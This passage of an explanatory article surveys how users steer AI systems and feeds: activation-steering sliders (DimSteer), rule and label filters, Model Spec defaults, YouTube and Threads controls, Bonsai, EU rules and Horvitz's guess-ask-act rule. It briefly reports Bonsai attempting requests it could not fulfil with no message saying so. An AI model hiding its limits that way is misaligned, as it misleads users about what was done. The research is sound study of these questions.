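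When participants ranked the methods for real use, no method came out significantly ahead. Their reasons depended on how clear their wishes were:

| State of the user's preference | Method participants found easiest | Main complaint about that method |
|---|---|---|
| She knows it when she sees it but can't define it | Labelling examples | She can't tell what the system has learned, or which label caused a mistake |
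| She wants to avoid one particular topic or event | Writing rules | Keywords miss the context |
| She has a clear, general wish, such as no hate speech | Prompting | The model interprets the wish too broadly |

Participants rated labelling as less demanding and less frustrating than the other two methods. One found writing prompts "almost more tiring" because she had to think about each one, apply it, spot a flaw and apply it again. But labelling frustrated people who already knew what they wanted. One objected to making dozens of small decisions when she could have stated her preference. She also worried that if all the comments she removed happened to mention Texas, the filter would learn to remove comments about Texas.

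These results come from one afternoon's work on one heated subject, with a 2023 model. Newer models may draw finer distinctions, but they would still have to learn what a particular person means by "extreme", and the participants who relied on intuition couldn't have explained what they meant by it.

### Sliders for changes nobody asked for

A user who can't name the change she wants might recognise it if she saw it. DimSteer, a research prototype by Mallavarapu and Gu, tries to find the ways in which a text could vary and offers each as a slider. It works in five steps:

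1. The model writes 30 versions of the text from the same prompt.
2. For each version, the software records the activations at one layer of the network and averages them over the whole text, which gives one long list of numbers per version.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which the 30 lists differ most, then the next two directions at right angles to it.
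4. A second language model reads the versions at the two ends of each direction and names the difference, for example "Formality". The software drops directions with near-duplicate names.
5. The user sees one to three sliders, with sample text for each end.

When she moves a slider, the model writes the text again with altered activations. For each token it produces, the software changes the activations *h* to

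*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · Σ αₖ*v*ₖ

where *v*ₖ is the direction for slider *k*, scaled to length 1, αₖ is the slider's position between −1.5 and 1.5, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. At 0 the slider does nothing. At 0.5 it adds a push half as long as the activations themselves. UPSHIFT and the dashboard for a chatbot's assumptions adjust activations in much the same way.

The sliders depend on the prompt. For an urgent message asking colleagues to join a call about a system crash, DimSteer offered Urgency, Formality and Directness. For a description of a thunderstorm, it offered Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance. DimSteer can only find differences among the 30 versions, so if the model always writes emails of about 200 words, our user won't get a length slider. In an earlier test of the method, about 73% of the top two directions for each prompt matched something people had asked to change, but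 those directions covered only about 44% of what people asked for. If a quality is missing, the user can type its name. The software then has the model write text with more and with less of that quality, and uses the difference in activations as a new direction.

Sixteen people tried DimSteer and an ordinary prompting interface, both running the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B. All had experience with prompts, and 13 used AI for writing every day. With each interface they revised five drafts, four of which were the same for everyone. Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders when using DimSteer, although the full version also accepts written instructions. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

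| Measure | Prompting | DimSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Felt more in control with it | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would rather use it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

The reductions in mental demand, effort and frustration were large and consistent. But not everyone felt more in control, and half of the participants would still choose prompting for their own work. Those who preferred prompting valued being able to explain exactly what they wanted. Several asked for both interfaces together.

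Participants generally agreed that the sliders' labels described the changes, but they did not rate the sliders significantly above neutral on changing only what the labels described. A user who raises "Formality" may therefore also get a longer email.

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they would not have thought to request them in a prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu think people recognized a wish they already had but couldn't name. One participant, who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable, said of the Dissonance slider, "I couldn't think of how to describe it." Her case fits that interpretation, because she had stated the wish before she saw the slider. For others, the slider may have created the wish, as the research on constructed preferences would suggest. Participants had also already seen the sliders when they judged what they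 would have asked for.

The study doesn't establish how much of the benefit came from discovering the dimensions and how much came from having sliders at all. Mallavarapu and Gu tried to separate the two by having eight more people compare the names of DimSteer's sliders with names that a commercial chatbot had suggested for the same prompts. The participants chose DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons. Similar shares of the individual suggestions from the two sources were useful (81% and 84%), but more of DimSteer's were both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%). Nobody moved a slider in this comparison, so sliders with names suggested by a chatbot might reduce effort just as much.

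DimSteer also took about 15 seconds to produce a draft for each new slider position, so users had to move a slider, wait and then compare two texts. People using Shneiderman's FilmFinder could watch the effect as they dragged a slider.

### Agreeing on how to do it

Users may care about the method as well as the result. They may want a coding assistant to use only certain libraries, or a research assistant to consult only certain sources. Terry and colleagues point out that an AI's process is often unfamiliar to people. An image generator, for instance, starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, so a painter's knowledge of how to build a scene is little help in directing it.

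One solution is to give the user a simpler process to edit, which Terry and colleagues call a surrogate process. Their example is a spreadsheet tool by Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues. The user describes a calculation in ordinary language, and a model writes the code. The software then uses fixed rules to translate that code into readable steps. If a step is wrong, the user edits it and resubmits the steps, and the model writes new code from them. People who tried the tool found that the steps helped them understand what the code did and correct errors.

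The fixed translation matters because it ties the steps to the code that will run. A plan that a chatbot writes before starting isn't tied to the output in this way. Our user might delete the apology from the plan "apologise for the delay, decline Tuesday, suggest two other dates". The edited plan then becomes part of the prompt for the email, but the model may still open with "Sorry for the late reply" because so many emails do, so she has to read the email as well as the plan.

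*LAPPI*, the paper on helping people set up optimisation problems, offers a stronger guarantee by dividing the work. A language model talks to the user about a trip, suggests places and turns her wishes into scores. A conventional solver then chooses among the places. In simplified form, it picks a value *x*ᵢ of 1 or 0 for each place *i*, to visit it or not, so as to

maximise Σ *x*ᵢ*s*ᵢ subject to Σ *x*ᵢ*t*ᵢ ≤ *T*

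where *s*ᵢ is the place's score, *t*ᵢ is the time it takes, and *T* is the time limit the user enters herself.

Suppose she has four hours. The model scores a museum 5, a cathedral 4 and a market 1. Including travel, they take three hours, two hours and one hour. The museum and cathedral together would take too long, so the solver chooses the museum and the market, for 6 points. If she says she has seen enough museums and the model lowers that score to 2, the solver switches to the cathedral and the market, for 5 points. Her comment changes the plan through a score she can inspect. The solver also keeps the plan within her time limit, which a chatbot writing an itinerary might exceed.

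In a user study, LAPPI's itineraries kept to time limits better and covered more places than those people made with the comparison tools. The guarantee still depends on the model's estimates being right. If the model estimates that a user will spend three hours in a museum and she stays for five, the plan that was best under that estimate will fail.

Editing a process also takes time and knowledge. Someone who has never programmed can't usefully choose between two software libraries. Terry and colleagues note that people sometimes need to see a result before they can judge the method. For example, a user may find that a fast, less capable model is good enough, or decide after one attempt that she would rather wait for a slower, better one.

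### Helping the user check the result

Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying that a result meets the user's goal from understanding the result. Our user can verify the to-do app by adding and deleting a few items, without understanding its code. She may be able to verify an image at a glance, but she needs help with hundreds of lines of code or a long report.

The steering tool itself can provide that help. In Wang and colleagues' study, the rule system showed which phrase in a comment had triggered which rule, and participants understood its mistakes better than those of the other two systems. They couldn't always fix these mistakes, because some depended on context that no keyword could express. DimSteer can highlight the words that differ between two drafts, and 13 of its 16 study participants used this view with the sliders. The highlighting would show that a more formal email had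 also become longer, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong date that appeared in both drafts.

A system can also reorganise a text to make it easier to check. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* describes DxHF, an interface for annotators who compare chatbot answers. It breaks each answer into separate factual claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between claims on the same subject. A user choosing between two drafts has much the same task as these annotators.

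Developers have little reason to build such help if their tests don't measure it. For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders examined what 11 well-known AI benchmarks measure. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing sources or signalling uncertainty, and neither did five further benchmarks. Of the original 11, only one scored whether the user can control how the model reaches an answer, and it did so only partly. The audit covered only what the benchmarks measure, so it doesn't show that chatbots fail to provide such help.

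The same researchers tested three leading models with an added instruction to support verification. The instruction raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. A user who writes "list your assumptions and tell me what to double-check" may therefore get a useful list from one chatbot and little from the next. An instruction that works now may also stop working when the company replaces the model.

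### What users may change and what stays fixed

All of these controls operate within limits that the model's developer sets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, which assigns instructions different levels of authority. Neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can override root-level rules. Either can change the lower-level defaults, which OpenAI expects to suit most people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents this freedom to customise as a commitment, alongside guardrails against serious harm.

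The 2025 Model Spec also separates defaults by how a user can change them. A user-level default stays in place until the user explicitly asks for something else. The assistant can override a guideline, such as one about style, based on context or what it knows of the user's history, so it may use casual language without an instruction if it has inferred that the user likes it. A developer can also limit users' choices, for instance by making a bank's chatbot keep a formal tone whatever they prefer.

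The desktop example shows that OpenAI doesn't regard literal obedience as enough. OpenAI classes the deleted files as a case of misunderstanding the task, and under the Model Spec, the assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This section addresses the part of specification alignment in which the user learns what the system can do. The same update clarified how an assistant should respond when a request depends on a false premise.

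In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Users can ask Claude to swear or to give blunt criticism, unless the business deploying Claude has restricted this. Users can't switch off its commitment to honesty or a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as the one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude can adapt its tone and play characters, but Anthropic wants its underlying values to stay the same.

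The constitution is more detailed about what a user leaves unsaid. For example, a user who asks Claude to fix a bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Anthropic wants Claude to mention other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. She probably also has unstated standards for Claude to consider, such as staying in the same programming language. If she insists on a fix that Claude considers poor, Claude can object but should respect her decision.

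Claude should give weight to a user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, while a user who has said she wants to become a better programmer may be better served by an explanation than by finished code. Both may type the same request, so Claude often has to infer which kind of user it is talking to.

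## Do people use the controls on their feeds, and do the controls work?

Social media and video feeds offered buttons such as "Not interested" long before chatbots had personality presets, so they provide better evidence on whether controls matter. A control can fail because users never find it, because it does little when they use it, or because it works but leaves them no better off.

### YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022

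In *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla Foundation report, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested four ways of telling YouTube that a recommendation is unwelcome. They collected data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to video thumbnails. According to a press account, *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, the button's effect varied among those who agreed to join the experiment. It could send YouTube a "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" signal, or remove a video from the watch history. For a control group, it sent nothing.

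The control group matters because recommendations also change for other reasons. Someone who rejects a gossip video may see less gossip the next week because she has been watching something else. The researchers compared each group with people whose clicks did nothing to estimate how many unwanted recommendations each signal prevented. They counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the volunteer had already rejected. Engadget reported the results.

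| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Still arriving, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

"Not interested" sounds like the obvious choice for someone who wants less of something, but it was the least effective of the four.

YouTube objected that the method ignored how its controls work, and the objection is partly fair. "Don't recommend channel" is meant to remove only one channel, but the study counts a similar video from another channel as a failure of the button. Still, a user who is tired of gossip wants less of it from every channel, and if none of the buttons does that, she has no good way to ask for it.

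Mozilla surveyed about 2,750 people, and 39.3% of them felt that YouTube's controls made no difference to their recommendations, according to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. In the qualitative part of the study, Mozilla found that people tried one button after another without clear information about what each did. Some watched videos while logged out, or through a VPN, to keep those videos from affecting later recommendations.

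The experiment tested whether the signals work. It can't show how many people find YouTube's own buttons, because the extension added its own button to the thumbnails. The volunteers also chose to install a tool for studying recommendations, so they probably cared more about the subject than most viewers. YouTube may have changed its buttons since 2022.

### A slider that did nothing

Users may like a control even if it doesn't work. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people an experimental feed with controls, some of which worked and some of which behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their settings, they often blamed themselves. The study also found that on people's real feeds, using the platforms' existing controls had little effect on satisfaction, and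 many people relied on improvised methods such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

In the online part of that work, a slider that only shuffled posts raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, which is a lot for a fake control. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment to find out why. It considers four explanations: people expect a slider to improve the feed and so see an improvement, people enjoy clicking, people like having a control even if they don't use it, or a shuffled feed is more interesting.

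They analysed data from 762 US adults, each of whom browsed tweets for 60 seconds in one of five versions of a feed:

- in date order, with no setting
- in random order, with no setting
- with a slider that filtered tweets by popularity
- with an identical slider that showed a random seventh of the feed at each position
- with a button that only swapped the first two threads

Each explanation predicts a different result. If people simply enjoy clicking, for example, the swap button should make them more satisfied.

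The versions hardly differed. The largest gap, between the working slider and the random feed with no setting, was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, so the fake slider's average effect was smaller still. Most people never touched the slider. Those who did felt slightly more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using the fake slider raised the probability of a high rating for control from 8% to 12%. The swap button and the random order had no noticeable effect on satisfaction, which favours the explanation based on expectations. However, participants chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways the analysis didn't capture.

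Hsu and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been larger in 2018 because people were more satisfied when they had more to read. The earlier feed displayed ten posts at a time, and moving the slider, even the fake one, brought up new posts. In the 2025 experiment, people could get more posts just by scrolling.

A company therefore can't show that a control works by reporting that users like it. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, the working slider didn't clearly outperform the fake one. Working controls could still be useful, because this slider filtered a feed by popularity, which few people may want to do, and a minute is too short to benefit from it.

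### Telling a feed what to show

A popularity slider gives users one thing to adjust. Since late 2025, Meta's Instagram and Threads have let people name the subjects they want to see.

| Control | How the user states a wish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's Manage Topics (2024) | Moves a slider for each preset topic, such as sports or travel | No limit stated |
| Instagram's Your Algorithm (December 2025) | Types topics she wants to see more or less of | No limit stated |
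| Threads' Dear Algo (February 2026) | Writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" | Three days |
| Threads' Your Algo (June 2026) | Makes the request privately | One, three or seven days, as she chooses |

Your Algorithm also shows users what Instagram has inferred about them. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), users can see and correct an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. The feature began with Reels, Instagram's short videos, in the United States. By June 2026 it also covered the main feed and the Explore page, for English-language users worldwide. Some recommended posts now carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change the preference behind the recommendation.

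That is a real advance on a "Not interested" button, which doesn't show the user what the system has concluded. But the summary only describes the ranking system and, like a chatbot's memory summary, may leave out things that affect what the user sees. The position paper *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that controls such as "less of this" act only indirectly on a model that users can't see. Deleting "celebrity gossip" from the summary might remove gossip from a user's feed, or the system might treat the deletion as one more signal to weigh against everything she has watched.

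Threads users can tell the Dear Algo feature what they want to see in whole sentences. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the example "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts." Meta launched the feature in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Users can repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. They can also view their active requests and cancel them early, according to Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option*.

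Because the post is public, someone who wants to see less about miscarriage or a war has to announce it. *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), Ammon News' reprint of a TechCrunch article, explains that Your Algo removes that obstacle.

A temporary request can have lasting effects. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, as saying that engaging with many of the requested posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing them. Suppose our user asks for more basketball during the playoffs and likes a dozen posts. Her request expires after three days, but the system may keep showing her basketball because of those likes. If she asks for less gossip, she probably generates much less evidence, because she sees fewer gossip posts that she could ignore. When that request expires, the system may return to its old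 estimate of her interest in gossip.

The announcements from Meta and Instagram give no figures for how many people use these controls or how much the controls change, and they don't define "more" and "less". If 20 of every 100 posts in our user's feed are gossip, a fall to 18 and a fall to zero would both count as less, and she would have to count posts to tell the difference. Mozilla's method would suit an independent test, in which researchers would let volunteers make requests, secretly withhold some of those requests with the volunteers' prior consent, and compare what the volunteers see.

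### Bonsai, a feed built from a description

Dear Algo adjusts a feed that otherwise depends on behaviour. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a system that leaves the user's own clicks out altogether. It works on Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers supply feeds, and it builds a feed in four stages:

1. **Planning.** The user describes the feed she wants, and a language model turns her description into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit. She can edit both.
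2. **Sourcing.** The software collects recent posts from those sources.
3. **Curating.** A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against her instructions. It removes posts that score 0, which means she asked never to see them.
4. **Ranking.** The software orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and she chooses which matters most.

Popularity is the number of likes, plus three times the reposts, plus twice the replies. A post with 10 likes, 4 reposts and 5 replies scores 32, so it outscores a post with 30 likes and no reposts or replies. The feed can still respond to what other people engage with, but it doesn't show our user more posts like the ones they linger over.

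Seven annotators compared a sample of posts with the instructions behind 14 of the feeds. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant, 16% as not relevant and 7% as posts the system should have excluded.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai in the summer of 2025, for a median of 11 days. They built 36 feeds, 15 of which had instructions to filter something out. One participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw politics, but with Bonsai got researchers' papers without their political posts. In an engagement-based feed, liking a friend's post to support them also signals that you want more posts like it. Another participant was relieved that with Bonsai she could like or reply to a post without worrying about what it would do to her feed.

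Some participants found it hard to write down what they wanted. One wanted to avoid a kind of promotional post that wasn't quite an advertisement, but couldn't define it. Another couldn't describe her sense of humour. One person wanted to see less about a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt uncomfortable putting this into words when others had to live through it. Several people suggested giving the system examples of posts they liked. Wang and colleagues' participants also used examples, labelling comments because they couldn't describe what they wanted to remove.

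The participants fell into three groups:

| Participants | What they did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Put considerable work into improving their feeds | They found the improvement worth the effort |
| 5 | Made few changes | The first feed was good enough |
| 6 | Stopped using the first feed or replaced it | It didn't meet their expectations |

Some failures came from the system's limits. One participant asked for accounts followed by the people she followed, and for users near her, but Bonsai couldn't suggest accounts that way and had no location data. It attempted the request anyway, with no message that it couldn't do what she asked. Another participant found that the posts he engaged with most came from accounts he already followed, so he went back to his ordinary feed.

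The study shows that a feed built from stated wishes is feasible and that some people value it, but not how many would. All but one of the participants were academics, a third already used custom feeds, and the researchers recruited them for a study about building feeds. Participants didn't use a comparison system, so their satisfaction could partly reflect the expectations that Hsu and colleagues describe. El Malki and colleagues say that the results don't generalise statistically. Even in this group, two people said they already controlled their engagement-based feeds well enough through what they clicked.

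### What the EU requires

Most people will never install a tool like Bonsai, so what they can control depends on what platforms offer. In the EU, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act sets a minimum. It requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must say which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several options, it must let users switch between them at any time, from the part of the interface where the recommendations appear.

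Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A feed of the accounts someone follows, in date order, can meet this requirement, as can a list of what is popular in the user's country.

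In some respects, these articles give users less than the newer controls do. A platform can comply with Article 27 by disclosing that watch time affects its recommendations, without telling our user it has concluded she likes gossip. Article 38 lets her turn profiling off, but gives her no right to say what she wants from a profiled feed. It also doesn't require platforms to make the option without profiling the default.

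Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to preserve the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal. If users have to choose the feed without profiling again each time they open the app, a count of how many use it will understate how many want it.

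Platforms have a financial reason not to promote these feeds. El Malki and colleagues cite internal experiments in which Twitter users kept on a chronological feed received about 38% fewer impressions per day. In Meta's 2020 tests of partly chronological feeds, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The companies assigned people to these feeds, so the figures don't measure how many would choose them. They also don't measure whether anyone was worse off. Milli and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and found that they wanted the political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking less than those in a chronological feed.

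### Does low use mean that people prefer inference?

Social Media Today argues that people ask for manual controls but rarely use them, and that most really want to open an app and see posts they will probably like. On this view, the controls are valuable mainly because they reassure people. The article offers no data, but the idea is plausible because a user whose feed already suits her has no reason to open a settings page. Five of Bonsai's participants stopped editing for a similar reason, and the rough estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users rate answers is also consistent with this explanation.

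But people also abandon controls that don't work. Someone who presses "Not interested" and still sees 89 of the next 100 unwanted videos is likely to stop pressing it. Others never find the control, can't tell what it does, or have to set it again each time. People who don't use controls for these reasons haven't expressed a preference for letting the system guess what they want.

An invented example shows why a single usage figure can't settle the dispute. Each column describes 1,000 users of a feed.

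| | Few people want the control | Many want it, but it is hidden and weak |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the control | 800 | 100 |
| Try it | 50 | 90 |
| Still use it after a month | 40 | 40 |

In both cases, 4% of users end up using the control. In the first, about 6% of those who notice it try it, but 80% of those keep using it. In the second, 90% of those who notice it try it, but more than half of those then stop using it. Outsiders could tell these cases apart only if the platform published the numbers for each step.

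Some evidence suggests that use depends heavily on the circumstances. In Hsu and colleagues' main experiment, about 30% of people used the slider beside their feed within a minute. In follow-up experiments, in which Twitter users browsed their own feeds, more than 60% did. The participants were paid and the slider was new to them, and the two groups differed in several ways, so neither figure predicts use at home. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed dislike of controls.

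A better test would randomly give users a control that is either prominent or buried and either strong or weak. If people mostly prefer that the feed infer what they want, few will use even the strong, prominent control once the novelty has worn off. If poor controls are the problem, many more people should use that version and keep using it.

A platform could also test the effect of the default by starting half of its new users on a profiled feed and the other half on a chronological one. Both groups would have the same one-tap switch, and the platform would keep whichever feed they chose. If nearly everyone in both groups stayed where they started, that would mostly reflect inertia. If most of the chronological group moved to the profiled feed and few people moved the other way, that would be good evidence that users prefer to have the system choose. The largest platforms in the EU already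 have to offer both kinds of feed, so the test would need little new software.

Even then, people might move to the profiled feed because it is moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, and later regret it. To find out whether they were better off with it, researchers would have to let people use each feed for several weeks and then ask which one they wanted to keep.

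## When should a system guess, ask or leave the choice to the user?

Suppose the writing assistant reads an email that proposes lunch on Thursday. It could add the lunch to its user's calendar, ask whether she wants it there, or do nothing and let her open the calendar herself. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for choosing between these responses. A mixed-initiative interface lets either the user or the software start an action. Horvitz was writing two years after Maes and Shneiderman's debate, and he wanted to combine automated services with direct manipulation.

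The system first estimates *p*, the probability that the user has a particular goal. The designer gives each response two values, one for when she has the goal and one for when she doesn't. The system then picks the response with the highest expected value:

expected value = *p* × (value if she has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value if she doesn't)

Suppose adding the lunch is worth 10 to the user if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, because she might turn down another invitation before she notices the entry. Asking is worth only 7 if she wants the entry, because she has to spend a moment answering, and −1 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0 either way.

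| Response | Expected value | At *p* = 0.05 | At *p* = 0.5 | At *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 30*p* − 20 | −18.5 | −5 | 8.5 |
| Ask | 8*p* − 1 | −0.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should do nothing when *p* is below 0.125, ask when *p* is between 0.125 and 19/22 (about 0.86), and act when *p* is higher. Once the designer has worked out these thresholds, the assistant only has to compare *p* with them. If it couldn't ask, it should act whenever *p* was above 0.67, so the option of asking makes it more cautious about acting.

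### LookOut

Horvitz's LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook, used two probability thresholds to decide whether to wait, ask or act. When the user opened a message, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or schedule something. LookOut waited if the probability was below the lower threshold and asked her if it was between the two. In one mode, it asked through a talking animated character. Above the upper threshold, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which she could edit before saving.

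Several features made wrong guesses less disruptive. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time, it showed the most likely day, week or month instead of making up an appointment. If the user ignored a question, the character apologised and disappeared. Horvitz also measured how long several people spent on a message before opening the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited correspondingly longer before offering help.

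Users could switch the automation off and have an icon mark the moments when LookOut would have acted. They could also set the values or the two thresholds, so a person who disliked interruptions could narrow the range in which LookOut asked. Horvitz doesn't report whether people scheduled meetings faster or made fewer mistakes with LookOut than without it.

### When a setting pays for itself

The designer could also leave the choice to the user. Suppose our user can write a rule for which invitations go into her calendar. Finding the setting and filling it in is a one-time loss of 12 for her, but afterwards the assistant acts exactly when she wants it to. At *p* = 0.5 she wants half of the entries, so the setting gives her an average benefit of 5 per email, compared with 3 for asking. The extra 2 per email offsets the initial loss after six emails, so she is better off with the setting from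 the seventh.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Situation | Ask when *p* is between | Act when *p* is above | Setting pays from, at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.125 and 0.86 | 0.86 | 7th use |
| Mistake is easy to undo (wrong action worth −2) | 0.125 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 13th use |
| Mistake is almost impossible to undo (−200) | 0.125 and 0.985 | 0.985 | 7th use |
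| Questions disturb her more (asking worth 4 or −4) | 0.5 and 0.73 | 0.73 | 3rd use |

When an action is easy to undo, the assistant has little reason to ask first. If a wrong action is no worse for the user than a needless question, it should never ask. The more disruptive questions are, the narrower the range of confidence in which the assistant should ask. It leaves the user alone more often, but it also guesses in some cases where it would have asked. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action can also do more harm while the user is concentrating on something else. The assistant then needs more confidence to act, and the best response may be to wait.

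A setting is most useful when the system is unsure what the user wants. At *p* = 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 per email and the setting 9.9, so the user would need 60 emails to make up for the effort of choosing it. People whose feeds already suit them have a similar reason to leave the controls alone.

### What the rule can and cannot price

Guessing, asking and settings differ in more than their payoffs on a single email.

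| Consideration | Guessing | Asking | Setting | Can the rule price it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's effort | None until a guess is wrong | Some each time | Mostly at the start | Yes |
| New user with no history | Relies on other people's behaviour | Works at once | Works at once, if she finds it | Yes, if it counts later uses |
| Unstable preferences | Lags behind changes | Gets her current view | Stays as she left it | Partly |
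| User lacks the words or expertise | Needs neither | She may answer wrongly | She may choose wrongly | Partly |
| Privacy | Needs the most data | Needs her answers | Needs her choices | Poorly |
| Wish to decide for herself | Decides for her | Lets her decide what it asks about | Lets her decide in advance | No |

LookOut started each new user with a classifier that Horvitz had trained in advance, then learned from that user's behaviour. Under the basic rule, an assistant tends to ask new users too few questions because the rule values each decision separately. At *p* = 0.1, a question is worth −0.2, so the assistant should do nothing. But if the answer would also settle what to do with the next ten emails, each of those emails adds 1 on average (0.1 × 10), and the question is worth 9.8.

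If our user's preferences change, her setting goes out of date. Suppose it makes the wrong choice for a fraction *e* of emails, sometimes adding lunches she doesn't want and sometimes leaving out ones she does. At *p* = 0.5 it earns 5 − 15*e* per email. If it is wrong more than about 13% of the time, asking about every email is better, even if the setting takes no effort to use. The rule can handle this kind of change, but not a preference shift caused by the system. For that, the designer would need to know whether the values in the table reflect the user's preferences before or after the shift.

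A user who doesn't understand a question may give the wrong answer. If our user answers correctly only 80% of the time and the assistant acts on her answer, a question at *p* = 0.5 is worth 0 instead of 3, mostly because wrong answers lead to unwanted entries. The designer can include this loss after measuring how often people answer wrongly, but that is harder to measure when people can't judge the result either. Terry and colleagues give the extreme example of a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem in geometry, which twelve expert referees could not certify after four years of work. Neither the user's answers nor her satisfaction would then give the designer a reliable value to use in the calculation.

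Loss of privacy is hard to weigh because it doesn't depend on which response the system picks. To estimate *p*, LookOut read the messages its user opened, even when it then did nothing. A designer could subtract a fixed amount for this loss, but the user can seldom foresee what her data might reveal later, and the people who wrote to her have had no say in the amount.

The rule also gives no weight to who makes a decision, apart from the effort involved. Terry and colleagues note that people often want to keep a sense of control over what they make, especially in art. The designer could represent this by raising the value of a welcome question from 7 to 12, and asking would then score higher than acting even at *p* = 1. But the higher value only records that the user wants to decide. If she has a right to decide, as she does about her own medical treatment, she keeps that right however confident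 the system becomes.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong values

The thresholds work only if *p* is well calibrated, meaning that the user wants the action in about 90% of the cases where the system estimates 0.9. Suppose the user wants it in only 60% of those cases. The assistant acts, expecting to gain 7 per email, but loses 2, whereas asking would have gained 3.8.

Language models seem to differ widely in when they ask users for missing information. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran three models 100 times each on office tasks with a piece of information missing. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Some of the gaps were harmless, so even a perfect agent wouldn't have asked every time, but the three rates are too far apart to all be right. Newer models have since replaced these three.

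*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested an approach close to Horvitz's rule. In simulated customer-service tasks, an agent weighed the information it expected from a question against the burden of asking. Compared with an agent that could ask freely, its questions took up slightly more of users' attention, and the average task score fell from 49.4 to 47.4 out of 100. In a follow-up with three GPT models, the researchers gave this agent and a simpler one the same limit on questions. The two asked equally often, but the agent with the rule chose less useful questions and scored 4.6 points lower for the same demand on users' attention. The results suggest that a model's own estimates may be too poor to base the rule on, though they come from only one implementation and don't refute the rule.

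The values can be wrong too, particularly when the designer's interests differ from the user's. Suppose a company wants people to see its assistant doing things, so it assigns −5 to an unwanted calendar entry when the true value to our user is −20. The threshold for acting falls from 0.86 to 0.57. At *p* = 0.6 the assistant acts, which gains 4 on average by the company's values but loses 2 by hers. LookOut's adjustable thresholds would let her correct this if she found them, but most people never open such settings. An outside tester could check for this problem by recording how often users reverse the assistant's actions at each level of confidence.

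### What interruptions cost

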